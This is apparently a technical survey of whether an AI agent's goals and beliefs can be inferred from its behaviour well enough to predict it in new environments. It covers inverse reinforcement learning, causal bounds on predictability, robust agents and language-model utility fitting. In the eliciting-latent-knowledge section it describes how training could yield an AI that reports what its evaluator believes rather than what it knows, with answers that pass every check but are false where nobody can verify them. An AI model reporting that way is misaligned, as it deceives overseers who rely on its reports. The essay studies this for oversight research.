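| Total value of the indirect route | 1.8 | 1.8 |

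The second utility function describes an agent that hates arriving at the halfway point and loves leaving it. It predicts the same choices as the first.

Ambiguity also comes from things that never happen. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, only the average utility over its outcomes affects the choice. Two utility functions therefore predict the same behaviour if, for every state and action,

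Σ P(s′ | s, a) × u₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × u₂(s, a, s′)

where both sums run over the possible next states s′. An outcome with probability zero drops out of the sum, so its utility can be anything. Before the swap, the agent can't reach the goal by *b* or the empty state by *a*. "Values the goal state" and "values doing *a*" give different utilities only to these two impossible events. In the same way, the utilities in a state that the agent can never reach have no effect on what it does elsewhere.

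Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if an agent is soft-optimal and the observer knows its policy, its β and its discount factor, any two utility functions that fit the policy differ only by potential shaping and by changes that leave the average utility of every action the same. If β is unknown, the scale of the utility function is also undetermined, and so is its sign if β may be negative.

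If the environment doesn't change, all the utility functions that fit the agent's policy at a positive β rank every possible policy in the same order, including policies the agent never follows. A perfectly optimal agent reveals less. If a mouse always takes cheese when it could have had bread or water, we can't tell whether it prefers bread to water. If it sometimes errs, and takes bread by mistake more often than water, we can infer that it prefers bread.

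### What carries over to a new environment

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) considered changes to three parts of the environment: its dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state), the discount factor, and the distribution of starting states. They proved that under the standard models of behaviour, observers can't guarantee that a utility function inferred before a change in dynamics or discount factor will have the right optimal policies afterwards. For a change in starting states, the guarantee holds trivially.

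The standard models are perfect optimality, the soft-optimal rule, and a variant of the soft-optimal rule in which the agent evaluates each action as if it would choose perfectly afterwards. The proofs rely on few properties of these models. The result for dynamics holds for any model in which only the average utility of an action matters, and the result for discounting holds for any model that potential shaping leaves unchanged. The discounting result also requires that the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next.

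In the halfway-point example, if the discount factor γ falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the indirect route is worth 1.78 under the original utility function and 0.78 under the shaped one. The direct route is still worth 1 under both, so the indirect route is better only under the original. The same problem arises if γ stays the same but an observer assumes the wrong value. Skalse and Abate point out that people usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which value produced a given policy.

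Skalse and Abate illustrate a change in dynamics with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right, each with probability ⅓, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one utility function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for either diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, trying to go right has an expected utility of 1 under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. On a dry floor, where the agent moves exactly as it intends, an agent with the first utility function would go right and an agent with the second would go left.

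The 2024 paper showed that, however small the change in dynamics or discount factor, two utility functions can fit the old behaviour perfectly but rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders in the new environment. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate had presumed that small changes would do little damage, but left the analysis for later work.

These are worst cases, and some depend on strange utilities. Potential shaping needs larger numbers to reverse a choice when the change is smaller. If γ fell only to 0.899, a potential of −100 would no longer be enough in the halfway-point example. An observer who considers only utilities of moderate size, or prefers simple ones, can dismiss an agent that loses 90 on arriving somewhere and gains 102 on leaving. Neither approach helps with the swapped actions, because "values the goal state" and "values doing *a*" are both simple, with utilities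 no larger than 1.

### Known policies and observed trajectories

The guarantee for new starting states covers an agent that begins its runs somewhere unfamiliar only because of what the observer already knows. In this theory, the observer has the agent's whole policy, with its probabilities in every state, and the agent can reach every state from its usual starting points. A soft-optimal choice depends on the current state and what can follow it, not on how the agent got there, so starting elsewhere changes how often each state comes up but not what the agent does in it. The observer could therefore look up the agent's behaviour in the policy without using a utility function.

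Observers usually have only *trajectories*, which are records of the states an agent visited and the actions it took. Suppose a mouse goes left at a fork in all of 100 runs and finds cheese. The right side, where it has never been, has bread and water. One utility function assigns 1 to cheese, 0.5 to bread and 0 to water, and another assigns 1 to cheese, 0 to bread and 0.5 to water. Both predict that the mouse will go left. If an experimenter puts the mouse on the right side, the first predicts that it will go to the bread and the second that it will go to the water.

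In principle, watching a soft-optimal mouse for long enough would reveal how it behaves in every state it can reach, because it takes every action with some probability. But if it goes right in only one run out of a thousand, an observer may have to watch thousands of runs to see it there even once, and a single visit shows only one choice. A perfectly optimal mouse would never go right, so the observer would never see what it does there. For an observer who has only trajectories, behaviour under a new starting distribution can therefore be as hard to predict as behaviour under new dynamics.

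### Learning from two environments

The agent's behaviour after the swap, which made the prediction fail, can also resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the agent takes *a* 90% of the time before the swap and 30% of the time after it. The two log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, so β(g + h) = 2.20 and β(h − g) = −0.85. The only solution is βg = 1.52 and βh = 0.68, so the agent values the goal (g) a little more than twice as much as doing *a* (h). In a third environment where both actions reach the goal, only h affects the choice, and the observer can predict that the agent will take *a* 66% of the time.

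Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined when this works in general. They let utility depend on the state and the action, and assume that the observer knows the full policy of a soft-optimal agent, which this literature calls the *expert*. The utility functions that fit one policy π are then exactly those of the form

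u(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With 20 states, the observer is free to choose 20 numbers. A second environment gives another formula of the same kind, with its own dynamics and its own v, and both formulas must yield the same utility. If there are 20 states and 5 actions, that makes 100 equations for 40 unknown numbers. Some of the equations may repeat what others already imply, so Rolland and colleagues calculate the *rank* of the system, which is the number of independent equations. The observer can recover the utility function up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than the number of unknowns, here 39. The missing one reflects the constant, which no behaviour can reveal.

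Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they share a utility function but have different discount factors, provided that the actions differ enough in their effects. Restricting the possible utilities helps too. An observer who assumes that the agent cares only about states, so that h = 0, doesn't need the swap.

Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't infer some utilities from behaviour, however many environments they try, if the environments contain an *exogenous* variable. Such a variable, like the weather, develops independently of the agent and of everything else in the environment. An agent may value sunshine, but it can't act on that preference, so its behaviour is consistent with any utility for weather. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent can't influence the weather, but if it gained some influence, the observer couldn't predict from earlier behaviour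 what it would do. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which utilities inferred from two environments yield optimal behaviour in a third, even though the observer can't determine the exact utility function.

#### How different the environments must be

Even when the rank condition is met, estimates from limited data can be very imprecise. Suppose the second environment changes the effects of the two actions only slightly, so that *a* reaches the goal 99% of the time and *b* 1% of the time. The log-odds of taking *a* then change by only 0.02 × βg. An error of 0.1 in the measured change, which is realistic with several hundred trials in each environment, becomes an error of 5 in βg. If the second environment fully swaps the two actions' effects, the log-odds change by 2 × βg, and the same measurement error becomes an error of 0.05 in βg.

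*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a worst-case example that satisfies the rank condition. The agent prefers one of two states to the other, but in both environments its actions have almost no effect on where it ends up. It therefore chooses almost at random, and the exact opposite of its true utility function fits its behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where its actions do determine the next state, a policy based on the opposite utility function performs very badly under the true one.

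Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes or no with an angle. The changes to a utility function that make no difference to behaviour in a given environment form a flat space, like a line or a plane through the origin. Two environments resolve the ambiguity if their spaces have only the constants in common, and *principal angles* measure how close the spaces come to overlapping further. The first principal angle is always zero because of the constants. The second one, θ₂, determines how well the result transfers. If the inferred utility function explains both experts to within an error ε̂, then the loss from using it under any dynamics is at most

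ε = ε̂ / [ησ × sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

where η and σ are constants of the problem. Reducing the angle from 60° to 6° makes this limit about 91 times larger. In their experiments, the two experts crossed a grid with the wind blowing north for one and east for the other. The stronger the wind, the larger the angle and the better the inferred utility function worked in two new environments. One of these had a south wind, and the other had no wind but had its actions shifted round, much like the swap of *a* and *b*.

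They also show, for a single expert, that if the candidate utilities can't differ from one another by more than a fixed amount, a utility function inferred in one environment works nearly as well in any environment with sufficiently similar dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers utility functions of any size and is about whether they rank policies in the same order, not how much an agent would lose.

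The guarantees are loose, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge. With the usual entropy and γ = 0.9, the limit for an agent with four actions contains a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million, so it is uninformative unless the inferred utility function explains the experts extremely well. The limit also gets worse as the experts become more consistent. If the agent with two actions always takes *a*, both before and after the swap, we learn that h is larger than g but not by how much, so we couldn't say what it would do if *b* led to two goals at once. We can infer how much a soft-optimal agent values things from its occasional mistakes, provided that it makes them as the rule assumes.

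### Choosing where to watch

When observations are hard to get, the observer's choice of environments matters. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses them. The observer has a fixed list of possible dynamics and can ask the expert to act under any of them. The utility function is a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, and the algorithm has to find the weights.

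It begins with a warm-up, observing the expert under each of the dynamics in turn. It then fits the weights by matching the expert's average features, as in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

After the warm-up, the algorithm estimates how much more it could learn from observing the expert under each of the dynamics. Under given dynamics, the expert's behaviour is sensitive to some changes in the weights but not to others, such as potential shaping and changes to unreachable states. The algorithm adds up this sensitivity over all its observations so far. For each possible change to the weights, it then divides the sensitivity that observing the expert under particular dynamics would add by the sensitivity already collected. The largest of these ratios is the *information gain* of those dynamics. The algorithm observes the expert under the dynamics with the highest information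 gain, fits the weights again and repeats.

The agent with two actions shows how this works. Suppose the observer has watched 100 choices in the original environment and one after the swap, and that a single choice is equally noisy everywhere. The gains are:

| Environment | After 100 original choices and 1 swapped | After 100 of each |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Swapped | 1 | 0.01 |
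| Both actions reach the goal | 0.25 | 0.005 |

The algorithm would pick the swapped environment. Once the observer has watched 100 choices in each, the third environment would add the least information, because the other two already determine both g and h.

Villin and colleagues prove that the largest loss under any of the listed dynamics falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of observation. The error in the weights shrinks more slowly, at about 1/√n, but the loss depends on the square of that error. After the warm-up, the rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are on the list. Under dynamics outside the list, weights that never affected the expert's behaviour under any listed dynamics cause a further error. Only a more varied list can reduce this error, however many rounds are observed.

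#### The experiments

In one experiment, the expert moved through mazes with three goals of different value, and the algorithm could choose among 100 mazes. Without its warm-up, the algorithm needed 20 trajectories to reach the accuracy that watching the mazes in turn reached with 100, which is the source of the claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations. But the mathematical guarantee requires the warm-up, and the version with it caught up only after about 60 trajectories. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up was longer than necessary. They set it to a third of the budget because they couldn't calculate the right length, which depends on the unknown utility function.

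The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls cut off all three goals. In these mazes an expert wanders at random, which shows that it doesn't prefer any ordinary square to another.

Another experiment used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 trajectories from a list of 10 dynamics, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new ones. They measured the utility that the resulting policy lost compared with the expert's. For a soft-optimal expert, this loss also measures how wrong the prediction is. It equals 1/β times the KL divergence between the predicted and the actual choices, added up over the states that the predicted policy visits. The worst losses, multiplied by 100, were:

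| Method | List of evenly diverse dynamics | List of unevenly diverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Algorithm with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Watching under each of the dynamics in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Utility function inferred under one of them | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Direct copy of behaviour under one of them | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Careful choice of dynamics from the list was little better than taking them in turn when they all differed from each other by about the same amount. It helped more when some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

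The last two rows bear on whether the intentional stance can predict behaviour nobody has observed. A utility function inferred under one set of dynamics did worse under new ones than a plain copy of the behaviour, which involves no goals. The utility function did better only when the observer had watched the expert under several dynamics.

### What the positive results assume

All of these methods assume that the utility function stays the same across environments. In the two-action example, an agent that took *a* 90% of the time before the swap and 30% afterwards might have had different goals each time. Two environments can't reveal this, because some g and h will fit any two log-odds, but a third can. If the agent takes *a* far more or less often than the predicted 66% when both actions reach the goal, something in the model is wrong. Some of the maze agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues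 trained went for the cheese in some positions and not in others, so a fixed utility function isn't a safe assumption for trained systems.

The observer must also know how the agent's choices depend on its utilities. Suppose an agent cares only about the goal and makes a random slip in 10% of its choices, whatever is at stake. An observer who assumes the soft-optimal rule would infer βg = 2.20 and predict that doubling the value of the goal will raise the agent's success rate to 99%, but the rate would stay at 90%. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer who uses the soft-optimal rule can get β wrong and still recover the right ranking of policies, but that no other error in the rule is guaranteed to be harmless. The observer also cannot safely learn the rule and the utility function together from behaviour alone. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that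 a method that looks for the simplest combination of the two always admits degenerate solutions.

Villin and colleagues also assume that the expert will perform under whichever dynamics the observer picks. This is a lot to ask of a person, but less of an AI system that its developers can run repeatedly in a simulator. If it is impractical to alternate between observing the expert and choosing new dynamics, the observer can choose all the dynamics in advance, initially assuming that the expert acts at random. The observer must still be able to simulate each of the dynamics, and Villin and colleagues have tested the method only in small environments with a finite number of states.

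Finally, the expert has to know which dynamics it is acting under, since an agent that valued only the goal would keep taking *a* after the swap if it hadn't noticed the change.

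## What an agent's unknown beliefs do to predictions in a new environment

An agent that hasn't noticed a change in its environment can act just like an agent with a different goal. Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct, which leaves only the utility function to infer. Bellot and colleagues instead assume that the observer knows the utility function but not the agent's *world model*, meaning the beliefs about causes and effects that would account for its behaviour. A world model in this sense implies nothing about how the AI works inside. They also assume that the agent always takes the action it expects to be best, and they work out which of its choices in a new environment the observer can still predict.

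### Grounding and predictability

The observer has a record of what the AI did and what happened next, but must assume some connection between this record and the AI's beliefs to learn anything about them. Bellot and colleagues assume that the AI is *grounded* in the environment, meaning that it assigns the right probabilities to what would follow each available action there. It may still be wrong about why those things follow. Grounding is plausible for an AI that learned by reinforcement in the same environment, since it has tried the actions many times.

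An AI is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. To rule out an action, the observer has to show that it would be a mistake under every world model that fits the record. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous actions. When there are only two actions, the two notions are equivalent.

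The *preference gap* is the expected utility of one action minus that of another, according to the AI's world model. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap lies between −1 and 1. The observer can rule out an action if a single alternative has a positive gap over it under every world model that fits the evidence.

### The medical example

An AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and its utility is the share of patients who recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, 0 and 1, and which the AI doesn't see when choosing. The AI is grounded, so it knows how often patients recover on each treatment. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1.

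Bellot and colleagues construct two world models for this AI, A and B. In both, the patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see.

| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug | With the drug, model A | With the drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | on treatment 1 only | on 1 only | on 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | on treatment 1 only | on neither | on 0 only |
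| 3 | 0 | on treatment 0 only | on 1 only | on 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | on both | on both | on both |
| 5 | 0 | on neither | on 1 only | on 0 only |
| **Recovery on treatment 0** | | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Recovery on treatment 1** | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the drug, the two models agree on everything the observer can record, and an AI with either model chooses treatment 1. With the drug, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0.

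The observer can't settle the matter by looking at patients whose blood pressure was already at level 1. All of them recovered on treatment 1 and only half on treatment 0, but these patients are types 1 and 4, and whatever put their blood pressure at level 1 may also affect how they respond to treatment. The drug also puts types 2, 3 and 5 at level 1, and the record doesn't show how they respond at that level.

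This also gives the bounds on the preference gap. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. From them, the observer knows that treatment 1 will cure at least 0.4 of all patients and treatment 0 at least 0.2. The other 60% might all recover on a given treatment or might all fail to. Recovery with the drug is therefore between 0.2 and 0.8 on treatment 0, and between 0.4 and 1 on treatment 1. The lowest possible gaps are

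treatment 1 over treatment 0: 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4

treatment 0 over treatment 1: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Neither bound is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Model B reaches the bound of −0.4. Model A gives treatment 0 a gap of −0.6, which would reach −0.8 if type 2 patients also recovered on treatment 1 with the drug. The observer does learn something from the record, since without it both bounds would be −1.

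### When an observer can rule out a choice

Theorem 1 generalises this calculation to any *intervention* that fixes some feature of the environment by hand. Let p be the share of cases in which the feature already had the new value, and let q₁ and q₀ be the average utilities of two actions in those cases. If the actions don't affect the feature, the observer can rule out action 0 in favour of action 1 exactly when

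p × q₁ > p × q₀ + (1 − p), or equivalently q₁ − q₀ > (1 − p) / p

The term 1 − p covers the unobserved cases, where the AI might believe that action 0 always succeeds and action 1 always fails. If the condition isn't met, a world model with those beliefs fits the observed data, so no analysis of the same data could rule out action 0.

In the medical example, p is 0.4 and the right side is 1.5. Since q₁ − q₀ can't be more than 1, no pattern of recoveries could have ruled out a treatment. The same is true whenever p is 0.5 or less. To rule out a treatment with the observed difference of 0.5 in recovery rates, p would have to be above two thirds, and with a difference of 0.1 it would have to be above 0.91.

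Predictions are harder still if they concern a rare situation that the AI can see. Suppose 90% of patients already have blood pressure at level 1, and a tenth of those have a certain symptom. The observer can rule out a treatment for patients with the symptom only if the difference in recovery rates multiplied by 0.09 exceeds 0.1, which is impossible because the difference can't be more than 1. The 10% of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes might all develop the symptom, and they would then outnumber the 9% the observer knows about.

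#### Records from several environments

Theorem 2 covers an AI grounded in several environments, each of which already fixes some of the features that the new environment will fix. Suppose the hospital plans to give the second drug and also put everyone on a low-salt diet. In the ordinary records, only 20% of patients have both level 1 blood pressure and a low-salt diet. Of these, 90% recover on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. The lowest possible difference between the recovery rates on treatment 1 and treatment 0 is then 0.18 − (0.04 + 0.80) = −0.66.

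Suppose the AI has also worked on a ward where everyone is on the diet, 70% of patients have level 1 blood pressure, and the recovery rates among them are the same. The lowest gap there is 0.63 − (0.14 + 0.30) = 0.19, so the observer can rule out treatment 0. Half of the planned change is already in place on this ward, which leaves fewer unobserved cases.

Adding environments never weakens the bounds, because the observer can use whichever record gives the best bound for each action. Bellot and colleagues state the theorem for any number of environments, but their proof that no tighter bound is possible covers only two.

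#### Shifts that nobody has specified

If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, the observer can't rule out anything (Theorem 3). The AI might expect every patient's blood pressure to switch to the level it didn't have before. The record then gives no information about how any patient will respond. The AI could believe that either treatment will cure everyone and the other no one, so the gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

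An AI can still plan sensibly in such a situation. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't know which shift has occurred, assigns probabilities to the possibilities, and plans using its joint beliefs about the shift and the current state. An observer who knew those probabilities could predict the agent's choices. Theorem 3 applies because the observer doesn't know them.

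Partial information about the shift helps a little. Suppose the hospital uses the AI for older patients who are like the original patients except that, for unknown reasons, 90% have blood pressure at level 1. At most 10% of all patients can be at level 0, so among those at level 1, treatment 1 must cure at least 0.3/0.9 and treatment 0 can cure at most 0.8/0.9. The cure rate of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0 is therefore at least −0.56 for these patients. For the reverse difference, the formula in Theorem 4 gives a lower bound of −1, but Bellot and colleagues warn that the formula doesn't always give the tightest possible bound. Here it allows treatment 1 a cure rate above 100%, and correcting that raises the bound to −0.89.

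### Weaker assumptions about the AI

Exact grounding, perfect optimisation and a known goal are strong assumptions, and Bellot and colleagues relax each of them. The table shows how much some of these relaxations widen the bounds in the medical example. It also includes results for shifts that are less well specified.

| Assumption | Lowest gap, treatment 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, treatment 0 over 1 |
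|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, drug fixes blood pressure | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Approximate grounding | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Goal only correlated with recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients, only the new blood pressure frequencies known | −0.56 | −1 |
| Unspecified change in blood pressure | −1 | −1 |

Under approximate grounding, the AI's probabilities can differ from the true ones by a total of 0.1 for each treatment. Bellot and colleagues estimated these bounds by sampling random sets of beliefs within that limit, so their estimates fall slightly short of the extremes. Moving 0.1 of the probability in the least favourable direction for each treatment gives bounds of −0.6 and −0.9.

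An AI with *bounded rationality* may fail to notice small differences in utility. In this model, it reliably avoids an action only if the alternative is better by more than some margin λ. To predict that the AI will avoid the action, the observer therefore needs the lowest possible utility gap between the two to be above λ instead of above 0. If recovery rates differ by 0.5, a margin of 0.1 raises the required value of p from 67% to 73%.

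If the AI follows the soft-optimal rule, the observer can't rule out any action, but the bounds on the gap still limit the probabilities. With β = 5 and a gap between −0.4 and 0.8, the AI gives treatment 1 with a probability between 0.12 and 0.98. A frozen prediction with the correct utility function and β but the wrong world model could be wrong by almost the width of that range.

#### A goal that resembles the observed one

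The AI may also have learned a goal that only resembles recovery. Suppose that at least 90% of recorded recoveries count as successes by the AI's standard. The lowest possible success rate for treatment 1 then falls from 0.4 to 0.36, while treatment 0 might succeed for everyone by that standard, so the lowest possible gap is 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. Bellot and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to bound the behaviour of such an AI.

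I think this is too optimistic as it stands. The formula always subtracts 1, so it can never give a positive number or rule out any action, even if every recovery counts as a success. It needs an assumption about the patients who didn't recover. If at most 10% of them count as successes for the AI, the upper limit for treatment 0 falls from 1 to 0.82 and the lowest gap rises to −0.46. A bound of this kind could become positive if a larger share of cases were observed.

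#### Knowledge of causes

Observers can also add assumptions that narrow the bounds. If nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery, patients whom the drug puts at level 1 will respond like patients already at that level. Treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 half, so the gap would be 0.5 and the choice would be fully predictable. Bellot and colleagues prove a version with a weaker assumption, which has to hold only among patients who are alike in some recorded respect. In both cases the AI has to share the assumption, because if it wrongly believed in a hidden cause, it could still choose treatment 0.

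### How demanding the theory is

These bounds treat every world model that fits the record as equally relevant, however odd it is. In the medical example, three of the five types of patient have unknown responses to two treatments, so there are 64 ways to fill in the missing results. Treatment 1 is better in 42, treatment 0 is better in 7, and the other 15 are ties. An observer who considered all 64 equally likely would bet on treatment 1. But these proportions depend on the division into five types. If the observer divided the same patients into many more types and again treated every combination of results as equally likely, nearly all the combinations would favour treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge the lack of probabilities as a possible limitation, and point to work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that weights theories by how well they fit the data.

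Two of the assumptions are also in tension. The observer needs data on the effects of every action, but an AI that perfectly maximises its utility would normally take only the best one. Bellot and colleagues suggest the data could come from when the AI was still exploring. They also assume unlimited data. With 100 patients per treatment, sampling error alone would make the bound of −0.4 uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction.

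The bounds matter only if the AI knows about the change. If nobody told it about the second drug, it would keep giving treatment 1, and the observer could predict this without knowing its world model.

Structural causal models, the mathematical framework behind these results, don't handle feedback well, and Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. The bounds are therefore poorly suited to shifts that an AI causes through its own earlier choices.

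Finally, some AIs may not simply maximise expected utility. A developer might train one never to do anything harmful, whatever the benefits. Its choices would then depend on what it believes is harmful, which the record only partly reveals. In the table of patient types, treatment 1 harms type 3 patients, because they would have recovered on treatment 0. But the record would be the same if type 2 recovered on both treatments and type 3 on neither, in which case treatment 1 would harm no one. For one common definition of fairness, Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never show that an AI believes it is treating a group unfairly.

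### What robust agents must have learned

In the medical example, the AI would make the same choices in the original environment under many world models, so those choices don't show which one it has. Fewer world models are consistent with an AI doing well in many environments. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that chooses optimally under a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. They proved this by showing how an observer could reconstruct that model from the agent's choices.

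The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the hospital gives the second drug to a random share of patients, and the AI knows the share but not which patients got the drug. Without the drug, treatment 1 has a gap of 0.2 over treatment 0. Under model B, the drug changes this gap to −0.4. If the share is s, the average gap is

0.2 × (1 − s) − 0.4 × s

which is zero at s = ⅓. An AI with model B therefore switches to treatment 0 once more than a third of patients take the drug, and from the switching point the observer can calculate the gap of −0.4. An AI with model A never switches in this experiment, so the observer would have to mix in a different intervention, such as a drug that fixes blood pressure at level 0. With enough mixtures, the observer can recover the whole causal structure behind the utility, including relations between variables that the agent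 never sees.

The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the error in the reconstructed probabilities is at most proportional to δ, though the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to choose well under any shift in the environment's mechanisms, and for other utility functions too.

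An observer who knows how the environment works can predict what a robust agent will do, because the agent's world model must be close to the truth. But the observer first has to know that the agent is robust. Theorem 1 of Richens and Everitt requires the agent to choose well under interventions on every relevant variable, and an observer who had checked all of those would already have seen the behaviour they wanted to predict. The argument isn't entirely circular, though, because the required interventions are simple, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value, and the resulting model also covers more complicated changes, such as a new relationship between age and blood pressure.

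Other conditions limit where the result applies:

- It holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how much the utility varies but not its average.
- The agent must know which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that unknown shifts are harder, so an agent that copes with those must have learned at least as much.
- The agent's action can't affect the parts of the environment on which its utility depends. This allows for diagnosis and classification but excludes mazes, where each move changes the agent's position. Richens and Everitt expect that this condition can be dropped, and Ceriscioli and Mohan published a partial extension in 2025.

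#### Agents that can pursue many goals

The maze case is closer to the setting of Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*. They consider agents that accept goals as instructions and can carry out long sequences of sub-goals in a fixed environment. They offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. For instance, a maintenance robot's choice between repairing a machine and fetching an engineer reveals something about how likely it thinks the repair is to work.

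From enough such choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Here n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequences the agent can handle, and δ is its highest failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With n = 50 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for an event with a probability of 0.5. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the error is at most 0.02, so the agent could be entirely ignorant of the event and still be within that limit. An agent that is competent only at goals it must reach in its next step needn't have learned any of these probabilities.

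In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, all the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

Richens and colleagues also describe a variant closer to what an observer of the medical AI would want. If the agent acts almost optimally by the standard of its own beliefs, true or not, the same method recovers those beliefs. However, the recovered model covers new goals in the same environment, but not necessarily new environments. If two things always change together, the model can predict both without showing which causes the other or what would happen if someone changed only one of them. The method also requires the observer to know the agent's goal. As Richens and colleagues put it, planning derives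 behaviour from a goal and a world model, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from behaviour and a world model, and their method derives the world model from behaviour and a goal. Each needs two inputs, so an observer who has only the behaviour can't use any of them.

### Asking the AI what it believes

An observer could instead ask the AI what it believes or what it would do. Bellot and colleagues leave out such answers because an AI's words may not match its actions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training could make the answers reliable. It addresses a problem that Paul Christiano and two colleagues posed in 2021: how to train a capable AI to report honestly what it knows, including things its developers can't check.

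In one example, developers train an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, using labels from a human engineer. If all the training labels are right, the AI could learn to report either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The two policies give identical answers until someone presents code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot.

Friedl and colleagues call a training environment *ambiguous* between two utility functions if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that training in such an environment might lead to goal misgeneralisation if every agent that performs optimally there is a possible result. The agent in their proof has a correct world model, so even knowing all of an agent's beliefs isn't enough to predict its behaviour in a new environment if its goal is uncertain.

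Two further theorems apply this to honesty. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally gives the answers the evaluator would accept, including the false ones. If the evaluator is always right in training but wrong under some other distribution, training might still produce an agent that reports what the evaluator believes instead of what it believes itself. Such an agent's answers about its world model may therefore be reliable in every test but wrong in the cases where an observer can't check them.

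Bellot and colleagues' relaxed bounds cover only unintended goals that are correlated with the observed utility in the original environment, among patients who already had level 1 blood pressure. Friedl and colleagues say the goals must remain correlated under the shift, which is slightly too harsh, since the derivation doesn't use the correlation there. If the observer can't assume any such correlation in the original environment, the bounds widen to −1 and 1.

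The impossibility result is weaker than its title suggests. It shows that training *might* produce the wrong agent, but not how likely this is, and it assumes that training is no more likely to produce one agent than another if both do equally well. In real training, some of these agents are more likely than others, as Brown and Young's maze agents showed. The result also applies only to training that depends solely on the agent's behaviour. For such training, it does rule out certainty that the agent is the right one, because the developers would need an evaluator that is never wrong under any distribution.

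## Whether preferences measured in language models predict what they do elsewhere

An observer can check whether a model's answers predict what it does, even if no training method can guarantee that the answers are honest. This is easy to try with language models because they will answer thousands of questions about which of two outcomes they prefer. Researchers have fitted utility functions to such answers and used them, unchanged, to predict the same models' behaviour in other tasks. Some of these predictions work well and others fail completely.

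### Fitting utilities to pairs of outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. A model's answer can depend on the order of the options, so they asked each question in both orders and combined the results into a probability for each pair.

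They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity. Every time a question comes up, outcome x gets a value from a normal distribution with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the language model chooses whichever outcome gets the higher value:

P(x rather than y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or 84%. Raising the variance of y to 3.5 lowers the probability to Φ(0.5), or 69%. With equal variances the formula gives almost the same curve as the soft-optimal rule for two options. Separate variances can describe a language model that is consistent about some outcomes and erratic about others, which a single β can't.

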